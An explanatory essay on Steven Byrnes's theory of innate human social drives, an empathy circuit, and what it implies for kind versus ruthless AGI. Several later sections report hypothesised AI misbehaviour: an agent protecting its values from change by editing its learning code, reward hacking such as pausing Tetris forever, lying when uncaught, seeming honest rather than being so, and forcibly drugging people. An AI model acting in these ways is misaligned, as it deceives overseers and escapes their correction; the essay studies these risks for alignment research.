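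*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, applies this to friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or tell a joke. The smile is already rewarding in this example, so the friendship could rest on an innate social drive, as Byrnes says it must.

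*Against empathy-by-default* doesn't mention shard theory, but its argument bears on the theory. If a learner's innate rewards included nothing social, a friendship shard would have to form from rewards for food, comfort and safety, and then last after friends stopped providing them. Shard theory's explanation of how such a value could form doesn't settle whether it would last.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to think kindness could be learned this way. Reward changes how a learner thinks, but the learner need not want reward itself. The child in Turner's example wants juice. Byrnes agrees with much of this. Discussing heritability, he says that whether Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her now, which is a different question from how much reward it would bring. He still gives the reward function an outsized role,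 because new rewards keep changing which thoughts appeal.

Turner and Byrnes also disagree about how much the genes can specify. Turner argues that the genome can't directly wire in a fear of death, because people learn the concept of death during life and its location in the brain isn't predictable. The same problem arises for a thought like "my friend is sad". Turner therefore expects that only a few simple signals are innate and that people learn most of their values. Byrnes takes the problem seriously but thinks evolution solved it, partly with innate detectors for faces and voices that train other circuits to respond to thoughts about people.

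### Can an agent protect its values?

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) explains how a value could outlast its original reward if the agent avoided whatever would change that value. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief but leaves their desires the same, whereas someone who tries a new activity and loves it gains a new desire. Experience can also remove a desire, but not if the agent avoids having that experience.

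Byrnes and Turner both accept that an agent can protect its values from change. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Similarly, a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. An AGI might protect its desires more directly by editing its own learning code. Byrnes cites Turner for the hopeful possibility that an AI with good early values becomes able to manage how its values change. But he warns that an AGI could protect bad values just as well, and that accidents of training may determine which values it keeps. Designers therefore face a dilemma about when to stop updating an AGI's desires.

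Avoidance protects some parts of kindness better than others. Someone who never steals never finds out how rewarding theft might be, but a kind person can't avoid sometimes helping people and getting nothing back. If she learns the way Byrnes describes, each time this happens she will value helping a little less, unless something renews that value, such as pleasure at the other person's relief. Avoidance may also come too late, because a child can't protect her desires until she understands how experience changes them, and spillover may be gone by then.

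A reply to Byrnes's discussion of heritability gives shard theory some support. The commenter, who cited Turner's point about reward, argued that the range of possible behaviour is so large that a person might need more than a lifetime to get from one part of it to another, even if nothing blocked the way. Early upbringing could then have lasting effects without fixing any value permanently. This is plausible for unusual ways of life, but less so for selfishness, which a person can try at any time.

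### Cannell's middle position

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks Byrnes lists too many innate social drives. In his view, most human learning serves curiosity and "empowerment", which is roughly the amount of control an agent has over its future. Researchers often define it as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions *A* and the later state of the world *S*′:

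empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

The maximum is over the ways the agent could choose its actions. A working light switch gives a child one bit of empowerment because the child can choose between two states of the room, while a broken switch gives none. Other people are the most complicated things a child can influence, so empowerment would drive a lot of social learning. Cannell regards seeking status as seeking influence over others, and revenge as ordinary planning influenced by anger.

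Empowerment doesn't produce kindness by itself, because a threat that always works gives as much control as a friendly request that always works. Cannell therefore adds an altruism system that mixes other agents' goals, as the learner understands them, into the learner's own. In his account, guilt, affection and generosity follow from altruism. He says the system is partly innate, depends on a learned understanding of other minds, and may be fragile.

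Byrnes doubts that so few ingredients can explain human social life, and he suspects that eye contact and disgust have their own circuits. But he is open to the idea that two or three circuits account for the most important effects. Both men include at least one innate social ingredient, which matters more for an AGI than the exact number. They also agree that a capable agent could work without it and that developers might fail to build it properly.

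### Values from culture

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay gave culture a larger role, arguing that cooperation can benefit even selfish agents and that people can use deliberate reasoning to extend their instincts far beyond their original range. The commenter's main example is utilitarianism, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally. Hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century, but some people now feel them viscerally. For most of history, people lived beside slaves whose suffering they could see, and didn't object. Human social instincts were presumably much the same then, so instincts alone can't explain the change.

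This is good evidence that culture shapes whom people care about, but it doesn't show that culture can create care in a learner that has none, since everyone who absorbed these ideas already had human drives. Byrnes thinks people copy others because they want to, whether to get something they already desire or because they admire the person. When the popular children at school take up skateboarding, it starts to look attractive to other children. Without such a motive, a learner could know everything about utilitarianism and still treat it as just another fact, like the capital of Uganda.

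The commenter also pointed to Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic that can reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions drawn from human writing and later training. This is a reason to think some AIs can acquire decent values from culture, but Byrnes's argument concerns brain-like AGI, which would learn mainly from its own rewards.

### Rats that help strangers

Researchers can control an animal's upbringing in ways they can't control a person's. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) placed a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube's door from outside, and the pair had a one-hour session on each of 12 days. The rats came from two strains, one albino and one with black markings.

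Albino rats learned to free albino strangers but generally not strangers of a black-marked strain. After living with one black-marked rat for two weeks, they also freed black-marked strangers. The researchers then had mothers of the other strain raise some rats from birth, with no exposure to their own kind. As adults, these rats freed strangers of the strain they had grown up with, but not strangers of their own.

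The fostered rats ignored the animals most like themselves, which is hard to explain if empathy is closely tied to physical likeness. Millidge could reply that empathy depends on closeness in the rat's world model, which is shaped by experience.

The results fit well with the view that helping is learned. A rat gets warmth, play and grooming from its cagemate, so it could learn to value that cagemate and other rats that look or smell similar. Opening the door also gives the free rat a companion, which may be enough of a reward. But the same pattern would appear if rats had an innate drive to help familiar animals and learned only which animals count as familiar. Young birds combine innate and learned elements in this way when they imprint on the first moving thing they see.

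Every rat in the experiment had the innate social drives of its species, and the experiment varied whom the rats grew up with. A test of Byrnes's claim would have to remove those drives and leave the upbringing in place.

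## What circuitry does Byrnes propose, and would it make an AGI kind?

The problem Turner raised about the fear of death also applies to an innate drive to care about others, because genes can't specify a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Byrnes says this problem had stumped him since 2019. He sketched a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, posted in November 2024, a month after *Against empathy-by-default*. He later turned the post into a preprint with the same title (2026), which he revised in May 2026.

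### From a face to a reward

Genes can build crude detectors into the brainstem for faces, voices, touch or the way humans walk, as they can for skittering spiders. In Byrnes's sketch, the detectors for people all switch on the same signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). A small learning circuit called a short-term predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag and can then switch it on by itself. So in the chocolate example, the girl can trigger the flag just by thinking about her brother, without seeing him.

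The flag makes her brain stop attending to her own body for a fraction of a second. Normally, her cortex's model of how she feels has to match the signals from her heart, gut and skin. During the lapse, it only has to fit the rest of her thoughts, which are about her brother. If he is delighted with a bar of chocolate, the model settles on pleasure.

Another predictor has learned over her lifetime which activity in the cortex goes with her own pleasure. The same activity now triggers that predictor, so the Steering Subsystem receives a pleasure signal while the flag is on. Together, the signal and the flag indicate that someone else seems pleased. Byrnes stresses that this is a very minimal kind of empathetic simulation, since she only has to associate her brother's expression with pleasure and doesn't have to imagine being him.

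The brain must also keep other people's feelings separate from its own reactions to those people. Byrnes's example is a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor of stress uses what the employee sees, and learns to predict stress when Zoe approaches. A separate predictor uses the employee's model of bodily feelings. It responds when Zoe herself seems stressed, but ignores how stressful she is to talk to.

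A further setting marks the other person as friend or enemy. A friend's apparent pleasure triggers reward and a friend's displeasure triggers punishment, while for an enemy the signs flip, which produces spite and schadenfreude. A brief jump in arousal makes the response stronger when the encounter feels important. Byrnes gives no equation, but the circuit works roughly like a product:

reward = *s* × *f* × *p*

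Here *p* is how pleased the other person seems (negative for displeasure), *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *s* measures the stakes. If the girl's brother is a friend (*f* = 1), is delighted (*p* = 1) and matters moderately at that moment (*s* = 0.5), she gets a reward of 0.5. If they have just had a fight and *f* has dropped to −1, the same delight gives her a reward of −0.5.

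### Why learning doesn't erase the response

In the toy calculation of the girl's reward estimates, spillover could persist if something blocked the error signal or supplied a real reward whenever her brother ate. Byrnes's circuit does both, using a different part for each.

If the predictor that detects pleasure kept learning while she watched her brother, it would make an error every time, because it would signal pleasure when her own body felt none. It would soon learn to stop signaling pleasure when the pleasure is his, much as people learn not to expect feta to taste like tofu. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body.

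The learnt reward model can keep learning continuously. It predicts a reward when her brother is happy, and the Steering Subsystem delivers one, so there is no error to correct. In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes illustrates this with a spider. An innate detector can respond to a spider in view, but not to the belief that one is nearby. If the brain generalized from the sight to the belief only in its reward model, it would soon learn that closing your eyes stops the punishment. But if a predictor generalizes before the Steering Subsystem issues its signal, the belief brings a real punishment and stays unpleasant. Byrnes thinks sympathy for an absent friend lasts for the same reason.

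The circuit explains much of what Byrnes had found vague in Millidge's idea that a brain region turns spillover into real reward. It doesn't explain how the brain tells friends from enemies. Byrnes attributes most of that to other instincts, and suggests that the brain gradually comes to treat people as friends when they bring good things, such as food when one is hungry. Ordinary rewards would then help determine whom a person cares about, while the innate circuit would produce the caring. This fits the finding that rats freed strangers of a familiar strain, though Byrnes notes that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

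### How much of this is speculation?

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the sketch goes on. He regards the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the shifts in attention and the pauses in learning. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". His case against Millidge depends most on the protection against unlearning, which relies on the shifts in attention and the pauses in learning, where his confidence is middling.

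To find the flag, Byrnes proposes that researchers locate one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, trace where its neurons send their output, and study each destination. He guesses that the flag is a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, an area often involved in social behaviour. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and he thinks one is achievable within years.

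Even if researchers found the flag, they would still need to show that learning pauses when it is on, which would require recording the predictor's error signal while an animal watches a companion. Introspection is little help, because the proposed lapses of attention are too short to notice.

### Sympathy, approval and looking away

*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

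| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The same circuit also produces Approval Reward, the drive Byrnes had invoked against Barnett. Eye contact triggers the flag strongly, and someone who looks you in the eye is almost certainly thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is likely to be about you, so you learn to want their approval.

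The stakes matter here too. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolized him. Byrnes also expects people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion, because faint social signals would rarely set off their circuit but eye contact still would. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

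Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, but helping is only one way to end that feeling. People can also think about something else, or persuade themselves that the friend is fine. They can come to see the friend as unimportant, as an enemy, or as less than a person. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention against their will, and love and a general interest in other people may help.

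### Why an AGI without such drives might be ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, posted on 18 February 2026, Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so. He notes that random actions almost never build a company or found a new science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. He knows of only two ways that succeed in practice: imitating skilled humans, or having goals for the future and searching for whatever actions achieve them.

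Reinforcement learning and planning belong to the second kind, and programmers designed them to maximize an objective by any available means. "It's good if the human is happy" then becomes a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes points to the long record of such programs exploiting loopholes, including one mentioned in *Foom & Doom 2* that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

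A commenter objected that people also learn from countless surprising observations, which involves neither imitating nor pursuing a goal. But learning facts this way doesn't explain how a system chooses effective actions, so it isn't clearly a third source of competence. The step from goals to ruthlessness is easier to question. The Tetris program shows what happens when an objective omits something its designers wanted. By Byrnes's own account, humans also use reinforcement learning and planning, yet most aren't ruthless, which he attributes to their social instincts. His argument therefore supports the conclusion that such an AGI will be ruthless unless designers write something comparable into its reward function.

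### Copying human drives into a machine

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) explores what designers might write. Byrnes would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and could remove spite by locking the friend-or-enemy setting to "friend".

Millidge's problem of embodiment also applies here. In a human, the predictors learn what pleasure looks like from the person's own pleasure. An AGI without human-like feelings has nothing equivalent to train them on, and leaving out even spite alone might disrupt its ability to read people. Designers could give the AGI human-like feelings, or they could have it watch many videos of people and then find and label the concepts of emotion it forms. Byrnes leans toward the second option.

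An AGI with a working copy of this circuitry could still care about the wrong things. In humans, the detectors respond reliably to family members and not at all to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AGI might be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune its detectors to people and rely on people's own concern for animals. The AGI would also need to keep paying attention to people when their suffering was unpleasant for it.

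An AGI with strong sympathy could be dangerous in another way. If it wants people to feel pleasure, the most effective policy might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward restrains humans from doing this, because it leads them to respect other people's preferences and take pride in doing so. He worries that an AGI might still change society's norms little by little until forced bliss became acceptable, but he also argues that an AGI with foresight could notice this drift and object to it. There should be a workable strength of sympathy between too weak to matter and so strong that it overrides everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.

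Approval Reward has its own weakness when one side is far more powerful. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would catch, or brainwash people into adoring it. But he also says that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly cares about being an honest person, and that pride in being honest can persist despite a large difference in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

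An AGI that wants a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to appearances. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. He thinks he became honest because he disliked being confused and loved understanding things, and this became part of how he sees himself. His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tells people what it finds. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also says he doesn't fully understand the mechanism that turns curiosity into pride.

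A commenter proposed making an AI so risk-averse, instead of kind, that it would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied that the same preference could lead the AI to give bad advice. If it got the payment for a plan that its developers liked, it might give them an appealing plan that wouldn't work.

### When should its values stop changing?

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also states more precisely the dilemma from Byrnes's 2025 essay on under- and over-sculpting desires. Suppose designers label examples of human happiness, and the AGI learns what to find good from those labels. If it keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually produce cases that the labelling system gets wrong, such as a drug that makes people smile while they feel nothing. The AGI would then learn to value the smiles. If it stops learning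 from labels, its understanding of the world will still change, and what it learned to find good may no longer match what the designers meant by happiness.

The same choice arises for moral values in general. Locking in "torture is bad" makes the AGI's later behavior easier to predict, but it prevents moral growth and may leave the AGI with a brittle rule in a world its designers never imagined. Leaving the value open means nobody can predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

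Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but notes that humanity would face them even without AGI. He leans toward continued updating, which is what humans do now, and hopes that an AGI with foresight would protect the values it cares about. He also no longer links stopping the updates with avoiding ruthlessness. He now says that stopping early can preserve phobias and risk aversion, but that kindness depends on the reward function responding to the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy.

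### Why today's language models are different

Byrnes doesn't apply the argument for ruthlessness to current language models, and in July 2026 he excluded them from the scope of *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, often written by a human, and it then produces text in the same way. Unlike humans, who copy others only when they want to, a pretrained model copies without needing a motive, so it picks up ordinary human decency along with human skills. A brain-like AGI would not learn anything through this kind of automatic copying.

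*Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) illustrates the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning with invented numbers. A model's chance of writing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after later reinforcement learning. Pretraining would account for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that chance. But the last eight doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds, so a small share of the training can matter a lot.

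Commenter Victor Levoso argued that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make Byrnes less certain that capabilities come mostly from pretraining. Another commenter, on the July 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, noted that most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Goals and dispositions may require very little information, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them, and nobody knows how fast it reduces a model's niceness. Byrnes largely agreed. He had written in 2025 that training on tasks with checkable answers favours success by any means and probably makes models more deceptive.

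The difference between the two kinds of AI is therefore a matter of degree. A more hopeful commenter suggested continuing to train a model's character as it learns, so that its existing values shape what it learns next. Byrnes doubts this would keep working over centuries of independent discovery, because the model would need some objective test of which new ideas to keep, and that test would gradually outweigh the human data.

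He also wrote in February 2026 that language models which rely mainly on imitation will never figure things out "way beyond the human-created training data". Mathematical results from that autumn count heavily against an ordinary reading of that claim. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that earlier attempts had got stuck on the limitations of two known codes, and that the AI discovered a new one that gets around them. OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. A startup using an internal Claude model then proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson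 and a colleague had posed in 2009.

In July, Byrnes said that mathematicians could absorb earlier AI proofs within their existing concepts, much as one learns a stranger's name. He contrasted this with the 200 years in which people built modern number theory. The comparison with a name doesn't suit the Unique Games proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem since about 2009, spent weeks trying to understand it. Byrnes's more demanding test is to seal millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and see whether they develop new sciences that build on one another. A few months of proofs can't show whether they would, and Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn his claim into concrete predictions.

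How the models learned to find these proofs bears on whether they would be kind. If they learned mainly by imitation, then imitation can make an AI more capable than Byrnes expected, and perhaps it can also give the AI human decency. If they learned mainly through reinforcement learning, his reason for exempting language models is weakest for the most capable ones.
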